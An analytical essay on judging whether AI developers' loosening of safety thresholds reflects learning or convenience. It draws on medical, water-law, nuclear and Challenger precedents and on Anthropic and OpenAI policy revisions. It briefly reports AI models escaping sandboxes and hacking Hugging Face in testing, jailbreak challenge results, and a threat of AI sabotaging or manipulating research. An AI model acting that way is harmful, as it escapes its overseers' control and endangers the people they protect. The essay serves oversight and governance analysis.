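A developer may argue that a commitment made sense when the company wrote it but that the science has since moved on. AI research and testing methods do change quickly, but "the science" can mean facts about danger or only the tools and words for describing it. A change in the tools or words can weaken a safeguard even when nobody has learned that the danger is smaller.

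### Facts, readings, methods and definitions

Doctors changed their minds about high blood pressure in several of these ways at once. The new fact came in 2015, when an American trial called SPRINT found that patients at high risk of heart disease were less likely to die if their doctors aimed for a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers) below 120 instead of below 140. In 2017 American heart specialists lowered the definition of high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. This raised the share of American adults counted as having it from about 32% to about 46%, without any change in their actual blood pressure.

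SPRINT also measured blood pressure with automatic machines after patients had rested for five minutes, which tends to give lower readings than a busy doctor gets. A new method can change what an old number means, so a clinic that copied the trial's target but kept its old way of measuring would be aiming for lower blood pressure than the trial did.

Sometimes people learn something by re-examining facts they already had. When Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders in 2025, it cited no new event or experiment, only a second look at its threat model. Such a re-examination can be a good reason to loosen a commitment, but the developer has to say where the earlier reasoning went wrong, and others should be able to check the new reasoning against the same facts.

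New methods and definitions need more suspicion. Anthropic's old warning test for autonomy had five tasks, with ten attempts at each, and solving three tasks triggered a warning. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of solving a given task, and about a 99% chance of solving at least three. If the testers counted only the first attempt, the chance of a warning would fall to about 6%, even though the model would be just as capable and dangerous.

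There could be a good reason to count only first attempts, for example if an attacker would get only one. The developer would need evidence that attackers are limited in this way.

### What American water law counts as new information

Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage plant needs a permit to discharge pollutants into a river, and the permit limits the amount. In 1987 Congress added section 402(o), known as the anti-backsliding rule, which generally stops regulators from putting a weaker limit in the next permit.

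Congress allowed some exceptions. Regulators may loosen a limit if they have information that was unavailable when they issued the permit and would have justified a looser limit then. But "revised regulations, guidance, or test methods" do not count as new information. Regulators may also loosen a limit to correct a technical mistake, if they had based the permit on their own judgement because no national standard existed yet. AI companies wrote their first thresholds in much the same situation.

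The condition that the information "would have justified" a looser limit is useful for AI too. A screener can apply it by imagining that the people who wrote the original commitment had the new information. If they would have written the same commitment anyway, the information is not a reason to change it. For example, the people who chose Anthropic's sixfold buffer in 2023 presumably knew that the science of evaluations was immature, so hearing it again in 2024 should not have changed their minds.

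Congress also provided that even a discharger that qualifies for an exception cannot get a limit so loose that the river would violate its water quality standards.

Applying the exclusion of test methods literally can be unfair. Suppose an old laboratory method detects 80% of a pollutant and a new one detects all of it. Water that used to read 8 units now reads 10, and a factory with a limit of 9 fails without polluting any more than before. Raising the limit to 11.25 would only keep it as strict as it was. AI tests can have the same problem. OpenAI tripled a model's score on a set of puzzles by changing two settings, and a cutoff chosen under the old settings might catch harmless models under the new ones. A developer could reasonably ask to move such a cutoff, but would first have to show how scores under the two methods correspond.

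### How a nuclear plant may change its calculations

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets plant operators make many changes without asking first, under 10 CFR 50.59. This rule determines whether an operator needs to apply, while Regulatory Guide 1.174 helps the Commission judge the application. Operators must apply, for example, to depart from a method of evaluation described in the plant's safety report.

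Under the Commission's definition of a departure, an operator may change part of a method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", or switch to a different method if the Commission has already approved it for the intended use.

The industry's guide to the rule uses the example of the containment, the strong building around a reactor. Suppose the building can withstand 50 pounds per square inch, and the existing method predicts that an accident would produce 45. If a revised method predicts 48, the operator can adopt it without permission. If it predicts 40, the operator needs approval. The building is the same in both cases, but a prediction of 40 would appear to give the operator 5 more pounds per square inch of margin, which it could use, for instance, to run the reactor harder. If the new calculation were wrong, that extra margin would not exist.

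An AI company could follow the same rule. It would be free to adopt a new test that makes its models look closer to a threshold, but somebody outside the team that built the test would have to approve one that makes them look further away. The approval should also apply only to a specific use, because a test that works well for software engineering may be poor at measuring help with biology.

### Running the old and new methods side by side

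Both rules are much easier to apply if the developer has run the old and new methods on the same models. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower score comes from the model or from the test.

Suppose a developer applies an old test and a proposed replacement to twenty models, including some it has already retired, with the same amount of effort on elicitation. It fixes the cutoff for each test beforehand. The results might look like this:

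| | New test: at the threshold | New test: below the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old test: at the threshold | 5 models | 3 models |
| Old test: below the threshold | 0 models | 12 models |

The tests agree on 17 of the 20 models, so a developer could truthfully advertise 85% agreement. But all three disagreements go in the same direction. If the three models involved are the developer's newest, the new test would clear the models whose release is at stake. The developer should name the three models and explain each disagreement using evidence that does not depend on either test, such as a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices.

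Explaining why two tests disagree is more informative than counting their disagreements. If two equally strict tests disagreed about three models at random, all three would switch from dangerous to safe one time in eight. Models from one company also resemble each other, so even a long run of disagreements in one direction may be weaker evidence than it looks.

Sometimes the old test stops working, perhaps because every new model gets full marks. It can then no longer show that a model is safe, but that doesn't mean the models are safe. The developer can retire the test as long as the replacement provides its own evidence and the developer doesn't just assume safety from the start.

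OpenAI came close to a side-by-side comparison when it assessed Astra. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. The second test supported the alarming result of the first, and OpenAI reported both. A screener should expect at least as much disclosure when a new test is more reassuring than the old one.

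A new definition takes less work to check than a new test, because the developer only has to apply the old and new wordings to evidence it already has. It can then publish both verdicts. METR (2026) did something similar when Anthropic planned changes to part of its February Risk Report. METR published one review of the report as originally received and another that took the expected changes into account, with an appendix on the differences.

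### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

In May 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 of its policy. The table compares the wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) with the new wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | Before May 2026 | Since May 2026 | Effect on the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
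| Possible harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Easier to trigger |
| What the model does | Significantly helps people create or obtain such weapons and deploy them | Substitutes for scarce experts, so that a team can do the whole job from design to deployment | Harder to trigger |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Unclear |
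| Compared with | Not specified | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Easier, if the old comparison would have moved with newer models |

The new threshold is looser in some cases and stricter in others. A model might help a team with most of the steps towards a weapon far worse than COVID-19 but be unable to replace a leading specialist at one of them. It would probably have met the old threshold, but it would not meet the new one. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19, would meet the new threshold, though it probably would not have met the old one.

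Anthropic explained that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". That is a reason to change the definition, but Anthropic cited no new fact in the changelog entry. Evidence could still support the revision if it showed that well-funded groups fail to make such weapons mainly because they lack expertise. In one relevant case, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its 1993 anthrax attack harmed nobody, partly because it used a strain meant for vaccines. The cult later killed more than a dozen people with sarin, a known chemical weapon, so a group that fails with one kind of weapon may turn to another.

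Mowshowitz made a similar objection to the new wording in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought replacing scarce experts was a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that path. For example, a model might find an easier method that an ordinary team could use without a specialist. Readers of the definition could disagree about whether this counts as substituting for the specialist. Anthropic's separate threshold for non-novel weapons covers some of the other paths, because it applies to models that significantly help people with basic training.

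In its August Risk Report, Anthropic stopped short of saying that its models could replace the scarce experts, according to Webull. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low but stressed that this rating was substantially uncertain. A screener would want to know whether the same models significantly helped well-resourced teams, which was roughly the test in the old wording. If they did, the change in wording moved them from one side of the threshold to the other. The practical effect would be limited but real, because reaching this threshold commits Anthropic to extend its existing protections to a wider range of uses.

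### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic defined its threshold for automated AI research in three ways between February and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) said a model reached it if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the rate of progress, because research also needs other things, such as computing power for experiments.

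In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the rate of progress. If AI would normally improve 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate means two years of improvement in one, or 81-fold. Instead of comparing with 2018–2024, Anthropic would now compare the actual rate with the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. It also added that the threshold would be reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

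Version 3.4 also requires the actual rate to be double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Continuing the trend must now be "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas before it was enough that it "could" do so.

The table shows how these definitions can give different results. It uses invented points on a scale of AI ability, and assumes that progress averaged 10 points a year in 2018–2024 and that the fastest extended rate without AI was 12 points a year. It leaves out the tests for what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue.

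| Rate now without AI's help | Actual rate | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25 | Met | Met | Met |
| 14 | 25 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| 11 | 22 | Met | Met | Not met |
| 6 | 12 | Not met | Met | Not met |

The change from version 3.0 to 3.1 could make the threshold harder or easier to reach, depending on how fast research would go without AI. If the original wording meant researchers' productivity, the new threshold is probably harder to reach. But the new option of replacing the whole research staff could only make it easier. Anthropic describes the update on its website as not significantly changing the substance of the policy, but its description in the policy's changelog, "some substantive changes" to the threshold, is more accurate.

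From version 3.1 to 3.4, the test for acceleration only became harder to meet. Any rate that satisfies the July wording also satisfies the April wording, but not the reverse. The revision is therefore a modest loosening. As Williams and Freund explain, reaching the threshold under version 3.0 committed Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap, and the later versions keep similar plans. The threshold also helps define the "highly capable" models that could oblige Anthropic to delay development if it were clearly in the lead.

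Anthropic gave a fuller reason for this change than for the one on weapons. It considered a case in which overall progress is constant or slowing but would have been much slower without AI, as in the last row of the table. Anthropic decided the threshold should not apply there. The threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. If other factors keep holding progress back, the trend may continue without accelerating.

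That is a sensible account of what the threshold is for, but it is again an argument about a definition. It also leaves out a danger that does not depend on the overall rate. In the last row, half of all progress comes from AI. A company in that position would rely heavily on AI systems for its research, and Anthropic warns in its own policy that such systems might produce much of the analysis behind its risk assessments and be able to manipulate it. Anthropic has a separate threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI, but its plans for that threshold are less demanding and consist mainly of describing the models, the monitoring and the risk in its Risk Reports.

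### The models that the July wording may have reclassified

The July wording may have made a difference within a week. It took effect on July 8, and Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models as of July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the faster progress of 2025, but it also thought its AI models were a key reason the faster trends had continued.

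If both of those beliefs were right, progress would have slowed by mid-2026 without AI. That resembles the last row of the table, where the threshold is met under the April wording but not the July one. Mythos 5 and Model 2 may therefore have passed the April threshold but not the July one. This is only an inference, because Anthropic does not say in the changelog how it would have classified any model under the April wording.

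Outside assessments show that it would take little to change the verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied an acceleration of 1.97, just short of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

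METR also estimated the rate of progress itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the estimate as roughly double the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, the choice of comparison can easily decide the answer. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) read METR's findings against the July wording, still current in November, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

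A few days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold by itself, but called the assessment uncertain. Anthropic is unlikely to have reworded the threshold in July to avoid ever reaching it, since it announced four months later that it had. The July change may have led Anthropic to recognise the threshold some months later than it would have under the April wording.

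Outsiders cannot settle that question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR has seen that evidence, so it could apply both wordings and publish only the two verdicts, which would reveal very little to Anthropic's competitors.

### OpenAI's announcement in August 2026

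On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover both training and deployment and to better reflect the abilities of future models and the environments they work in. Axios called this a rewrite and noted that most of the document dated from 2023. A threshold's age is weak evidence that it is wrong. OpenAI had also reworded its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in April 2025, so the definition Astra was approaching was only sixteen months old.

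OpenAI was able to apply the old definition, too, which described something experts could check. It classified Astra as Critical less than four weeks after its first warning, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By then, Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer underneath, and had found a way to take full control of a well-protected operating system.

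The company did have new facts, but they supported stricter rules. Another of its unreleased models had hacked Hugging Face during testing. Astra was the first model OpenAI classified as Critical, the level at which the framework requires safeguards during development, so the model that did the hacking had been below that level. This suggests OpenAI had set the threshold too high, at least for models that run code and can reach the internet. OpenAI responded by strengthening its monitoring and isolation of research systems, and nothing in its announcement suggests it meant to weaken the thresholds.

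When OpenAI publishes the new framework, it should say how it would classify GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra under both the old and new wording. If a model that is Critical under the old wording would be only High under the new, OpenAI would have to point to something it had learned about the danger since September. Mowshowitz accepts that developers should sometimes loosen their rules, but wants a much higher bar when a model is about to trigger them.

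### The dispute over radiation limits

American radiation limits are the subject of a much older argument about whether new science has made a safety rule outdated. The limits rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Regulators combine it with the ALARA principle, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" even when they are already below the legal limit. Critics of the model think the body can repair the damage from small doses, and some think small doses are beneficial.

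The dispute has lasted for decades because the effects at low doses are hard to measure. The legal limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert a year from licensed activities, about a third of what an average American receives from natural sources. A common estimate of the risk is 5% per sievert. If 100,000 people each received 1 millisievert, that estimate would imply about five extra deaths from cancer. Around 20,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily move that number by more than 100, so no study of that size could distinguish five extra deaths from none.

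In 2015, three petitions asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop relying on the model. One, from the nuclear medicine specialist Carol Marcus, proposed raising the public limit to the 50 millisieverts allowed for workers. The Commission denied all three in August 2021. It acknowledged that the risk at low doses was uncertain, but found that the petitioners had not given an adequate basis for abandoning the model, which national and international advisory bodies still supported.

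Some of the most important evidence since then favours the model. In 2023 the epidemiologist David Richardson and colleagues published a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. The death rate from solid cancers rose by about 52% per gray, which is equivalent to a sievert for most of the radiation these workers received. The increase was, if anything, steeper at doses below a tenth of a gray. But a study in Kerala, India, of people who live with unusually high natural radiation found no clear excess of cancer.

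In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that called the model scientifically unsound. It directed the Commission to reconsider the model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. The order cited no study, and it gave the Commission until November 2026 to finish its new rules. The Commission sought public comments on the question that summer. In July 2025, the Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory recommended dropping ALARA and raising the public limit to 5 millisieverts. E&E News reported in January 2026 that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had ordered the department to remove ALARA from its own rules, which cover its laboratories and some new reactors.

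By the standard of section 402(o), the order reinterpreted facts that were mostly already available, without identifying the mistake in the old interpretation. It also shifted the burden of proof. In 2021 the petitioners lost because they could not show that low doses were harmless, whereas under the order supporters of the model could lose because they cannot show harm. The evidence at the lowest doses is too weak to prove either, so the outcome depends heavily on who bears the burden.

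A regulator could make a better argument for relaxing the limits without rejecting the linear model. Under that model, a year at 5 millisieverts adds about a 1 in 4,000 chance of a fatal cancer. The regulator could accept that figure and still argue that the risk is tolerable, or that the money spent on reducing it would save more lives elsewhere. People could debate those claims using figures for costs and deaths, but calling the model unscientific avoids that debate.

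The Commission's 2021 decision also makes it harder to abandon the model. Under the *Fox* ruling, the Commission would have to explain why the advisory bodies it relied on then were wrong, and how it interprets the 2023 study of nuclear workers.

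## How can a screener tell learning from convenience?

A developer that asks to loosen a commitment usually believes its own reasons, so a screener who looks only for dishonesty will miss most of the bad requests. Even honest people check a claim less carefully when they want it to be true.

### Why honest people go easy on good news

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published three experiments on how much evidence people want before they accept a conclusion. In the first, participants turned over cards with information about two students to decide which was more intelligent. When one student was unpleasant, participants needed fewer cards to judge him the less intelligent of the two than to judge him the more intelligent.

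The other two experiments used a fake medical test. Participants dipped a strip of paper in their saliva to find out whether they lacked an enzyme, which would supposedly put them at risk of pancreatic disease. Some heard that the strip would change colour if they were healthy, and others that it would change if they lacked the enzyme. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, which was bad news for the first group and good news for the second.

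Participants had to put the strip in an envelope as soon as they thought the test had finished. Those with bad news waited about half a minute longer than those with good news. About half of them also rechecked the result, for example by dipping the strip again, compared with about a fifth of those with good news. People with bad news also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more recent events in their lives that might have affected its result.

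The people with good news stopped checking sooner, but they did nothing dishonest. Dawson (2002) and two colleagues used a model in which people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome claim and whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one. The second question makes them look for flaws. In the team's experiments, people were much better at choosing evidence that could disprove a rule when the rule implied that they would die young.

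In a review of research on this bias, Kunda (1990) argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. A reasonable-sounding justification is therefore weak evidence for a screener, because a developer would probably have one whether its motive was learning or convenience. Expertise may not help much, since an expert can think of more justifications than a beginner.

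Many people at AI companies believe the world will be safer if their own company stays in front. This gives them a moral reason as well as a financial one to want a launch to go ahead, and they may find the moral reason harder to distrust.

### Medical trials that changed what they measured

Medical researchers try to guard against this bias by recording, before a trial starts, which outcomes they will measure. In late 2015 the physician Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford checked whether researchers kept to these plans. Their project, COMPare, covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over about six weeks.

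The researchers reported their outcomes as planned in only nine of the 67 trials. In total, they left out 354 outcomes they had promised to report and added 357 new ones without saying so. Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about the other 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published none.

Switching outcomes makes false positives more likely. Suppose a drug has no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, but each has a 5% chance of looking significant anyway. The probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A researcher who can choose the main outcome after seeing the results can therefore report a success in about four in ten trials of useless drugs.

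COMPare accepted a change to a trial's planned measures if the published report disclosed it, because researchers sometimes discover that a planned measure doesn't work. The discrepancies don't show why each team departed from its plan, and some researchers may have lost track of the plan. But a reader who doesn't know about a switch can't judge whether there was a good reason for it.

An AI developer has the same freedom if it decides which tests count towards a threshold after seeing the scores. Anthropic does fairly well by COMPare's standard because it keeps a changelog. OpenAI did worse in 2025, when its list of key changes didn't mention that it had dropped its rule on summarising evidence.

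### How NASA got used to damaged seals

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were meant to seal each joint, but in the cold that morning the rubber was too stiff to do so.

NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that the seals were not working as designed. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the O-rings at all. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had burned away part of an O-ring. They studied the damage and concluded that the ring could have lost more material and still sealed, and the shuttle kept flying. When they found erosion after later flights, they compared it with damage they had already accepted.

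In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot that had blown past the first O-ring in two joints. That April, an O-ring in another joint, at the rocket's nozzle, failed to seal, and hot gas began to erode the backup ring too. NASA then made the problem a formal launch constraint, so it had to resolve the problem or waive the constraint before flying. It waived the constraint for one flight after another.

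The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to one of the arguments for flying. Officials had noted that the erosion on the January 1985 flight went only a third as deep as a cut that would make an O-ring fail, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman wrote that erosion was "not something from which safety can be inferred". He compared the O-ring to a bridge beam that was not supposed to crack at all. If ordinary traffic cracks the beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so there was no reason to expect it to stop at a third on the next flight.

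AI developers could make the same mistake with safeguards that partly fail. If an attacker gets past a filter that should have stopped them and a human reviewer happens to notice, the developer has learned that its filter is weaker than it thought. It should not record this as proof that the safeguards are stronger than they need to be.

### The night before the launch

On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers told NASA in a conference call that it should not launch below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight. The forecast for the morning was far colder. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, complained that the eve of a launch was a terrible time to invent a new temperature limit. Thiokol's executives asked to confer privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and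 the company returned to the call and recommended launching.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, later testified that they had in effect been told to prove that it was unsafe. He said this was "in total reverse to what the position usually is", since normally the people who wanted to fly had to show that it was safe. The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail, and under the usual rule they would not have needed to.

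Mulloy was right that the new limit came very late, but the engineers had little to gain from it, since a delay would annoy their company's most important customer. Late changes are more suspicious when they are convenient for the people proposing them.

The evidence was also stronger than anyone on the call realised. They had compared only the flights with seal damage, and because some of those were cold and some warm, temperature didn't seem to matter much. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley reanalysed the data and included the flights without damage. The table covers the main booster joints on the 23 earlier flights for which NASA had data.

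| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damaged O-rings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage. Dalal and colleagues estimated that launching at 31°F carried at least a 13% risk of a catastrophic seal failure, and that waiting until it was 60°F would have cut the risk to about 2%. The 13% figure is uncertain because it depends on extending the pattern 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, but that uncertainty was also a reason to wait.

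Leaving out the undamaged flights made the launch look safer, but the engineers who wanted to stop it had made the same mistake. A screener therefore shouldn't assume that convenience motivated a bad analysis, even when the error favours what management wants.

### Diane Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed their safety rules, which allowed them to waive a constraint if they documented their reasons. Many people had concluded that the managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to their schedule, and Vaughan expected something similar when she began her research.

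Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly noticed a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, studied it, and decided that the risk was acceptable. Each decision then became the standard for judging the next sign. Each step seemed reasonable to people who had taken part in the earlier ones, but an outsider who compared the latest flight with the original design would have been alarmed. She called this process the normalization of deviance. Budgets and schedules shaped what people at NASA saw as normal, so nobody had to decide consciously to gamble with the crew's lives.

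If Vaughan is right, checking whether a developer followed its own procedures is not enough, since NASA had plenty of procedures too. A screener should compare each proposed revision with the original commitment as well as the latest version, and ask whether the people who wrote the original would have accepted all the changes at once. It also helps if the screener took no part in approving the earlier revisions.

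### Signs that a reason may be convenient

Dates are the easiest thing to check. If a developer began a study before the commitment became inconvenient, the inconvenience cannot have been the reason for starting it. A study from the last few weeks before a launch may be just as good, but the screener should find out what the researchers were asked to do. Researchers asked how dangerous a model is tend to write a different report from researchers asked whether dropping a requirement can be justified.

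The screener also needs to know when the commitment would next have constrained the developer. Launch dates and training schedules usually show this, and a developer can share them with a screener in confidence. A commitment may start to constrain a developer before the public knows, because engineers know months ahead that a model is likely to cross a threshold.

A company that sets its thresholds partly by guesswork will set some too strict and some too loose. If it is learning, it should correct both kinds of mistake. Strict thresholds cause more complaints, so even an honest developer will probably loosen more often than it tightens, but it should be able to point to a few tightenings that placed a burden on it. Small tightenings that don't constrain the developer are weak evidence, since it could add them to make a revision look balanced.

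A developer whose reason comes from learning should also be able to make predictions from it. If a developer says a filter is unnecessary because determined attackers already use other tools, it should expect to find those attackers using them and be willing to restore the filter if it doesn't. A developer that says only that it wants a policy to be "more flexible" has predicted nothing, so no later discovery could count against its reason.

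Finally, a screener should ask who disagreed. The senior NASA officials who approved the *Challenger* launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it, because the company's recommendation to launch did not mention the dispute. If objections were recorded, the screener can check whether anybody answered them. If none were, the staff may have agreed or may have been afraid to speak, and the screener might need to interview them to find out which.

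### How much should bad timing count?

Suppose a screener thinks there is a 60% chance that a commitment is too strict, then learns that the developer proposed loosening it in the last month before it took effect. How much the screener should change that estimate depends on how often developers make proposals this late when a commitment is too strict, and how often they do when it isn't.

Suppose 50% of justified proposals and 80% of unjustified ones come in the last month. The likelihood ratio for a proposal that comes then is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The screener's odds that the proposal was justified were 60 to 40, or 1.5. They fall to 1.5 × 0.625, or about 0.94, which is a probability of 48%.

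The answer would be very different if justified proposals were spread evenly over a year, because only about 8% would come in the last month. The table compares the two cases, and its last column shows how strong further evidence would have to be to raise the probability to 90%, the standard of proof in the earlier example of a reversible change.

| | Justified proposals that come late | Unjustified proposals that come late | Probability that the commitment is too strict | Likelihood ratio still needed |
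| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before considering timing | | | 60% | 6 |
| Justified proposals often come late | 50% | 80% | 48% | 9.6 |
| Justified proposals come evenly over a year | 8% | 80% | 14% | about 58 |

The first two rows differ modestly. A screener who had been ready to accept evidence with a ratio of 6 should now ask for 9.6. A good study with a ratio of 20 would be enough, raising the probability from 48% to about 95%, but it would not be enough in the last row.

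Nobody has measured these percentages for AI companies. A screener could start by collecting past revisions and recording which came just before a commitment would bind and which later turned out to be justified. Until then, anyone who claims that suspicious timing proves bad faith is guessing that justified revisions rarely come so late.

Several signs together are also weaker evidence than they look, because they can share a cause. A hurried revision will often come late, lack earlier evidence and leave no record of dissent. Multiplying a separate ratio for each sign would count the hurry three times.

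### Anthropic's insider exclusion of May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy is a good test case for these signs because its changelog lists only one change and the dates are public. The change was to the security part of ASL-3, which required Anthropic to be highly protected against most attempts to steal its model weights.

Before version 2.2, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill, as anyone in the company who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered other insiders. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" to a footnote.

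| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic specifies which attackers ASL-3 security covers. It also publishes non-binding plans to limit employees' access to weights and to simulate insider attacks |
| After February 2025 | Having released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decides to apply ASL-3 to its next, most advanced model |
| May 14, 2025 | Version 2.2 widens the insider exclusion |
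| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 and activates ASL-3 |
| February 2026 | Version 3.0 replaces the policy |

Crouse (2025) gives the last date in May in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports the decision to prepare ASL-3 early. Anthropic therefore knew when it widened the exclusion that the standard would soon apply.

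For weapons, Anthropic relied on its argument that a universal jailbreak was a more likely route to mass misuse than theft by an employee. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic argued that the main danger was an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which does not generally require anyone to steal the weights.

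One critic, writing the day after the launch, replied that outsiders could not tell how many employees had the relevant access, and that it might be a large share of the technical staff. The exclusion could also weaken protection against attackers the standard still covered, because criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. The critic had some sympathy for the argument about weapons but thought the one about automated research was wrong, because a less careful company or a hostile government could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. The critic also suspected that Anthropic's security had met the new standard but not the old one, which would have breached its policy before the change. They accepted that Anthropic might have complied through temporary measures, and did not think weaker security for this one model mattered much.

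Anthropic's own tests also weaken the argument about jailbreaks. ASL-3 included new filters designed to make universal jailbreaks rare. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with an earlier version of these filters. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and they needed an average of about 50 hours. If jailbreaks become that difficult, theft accounts for a larger share of the remaining danger. In the same report, Anthropic considers weight theft unlikely "in light of our safeguards", so the case for requiring less protection against theft partly relied on having that protection.

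Anthropic still had controls on the people it had excluded. An employee who wanted access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. Anthropic had also begun limiting how quickly data could leave its secure systems, which makes very large files harder to steal. When it activated ASL-3, it promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The revision may have changed little about Anthropic's security, but the company no longer had to show that these controls would stop an employee who was allowed to request access.

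Several of the signs count against the revision. It came eight days before the standard took effect. The changelog cites no incident or study from the seven months since Anthropic had last defined the standard's scope, and Anthropic could have made the same argument for the change then. Anthropic published no internal objections, and its policy asked for internal feedback on reports about capabilities and safeguards but not on changes to the policy itself.

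It was also the second requirement Anthropic dropped before the same launch, after the promise to define the next safety level in advance. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic disclosed the first change in a marked-up copy of the policy but did not highlight it on the web page listing its revisions. The version that dropped the promise did set out capability thresholds for the next level.

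Other evidence favours Anthropic. It applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed it. The policy required this if Anthropic could not rule out the need, but a company seeking only convenience could have claimed to rule it out and avoided the standard. Anthropic instead introduced more than 100 new security controls. This is hard to explain by convenience alone, but it fits a company that sincerely wanted the safeguards and was running out of time to finish them.

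Anthropic's reason implies two things that could be checked. The first is that few employees fall into the excluded group, and Anthropic could publish roughly how many do. The second is that people who want help with weapons will look for jailbreaks more than for stolen weights. Anthropic already pays outside firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks, so it could report what they find.

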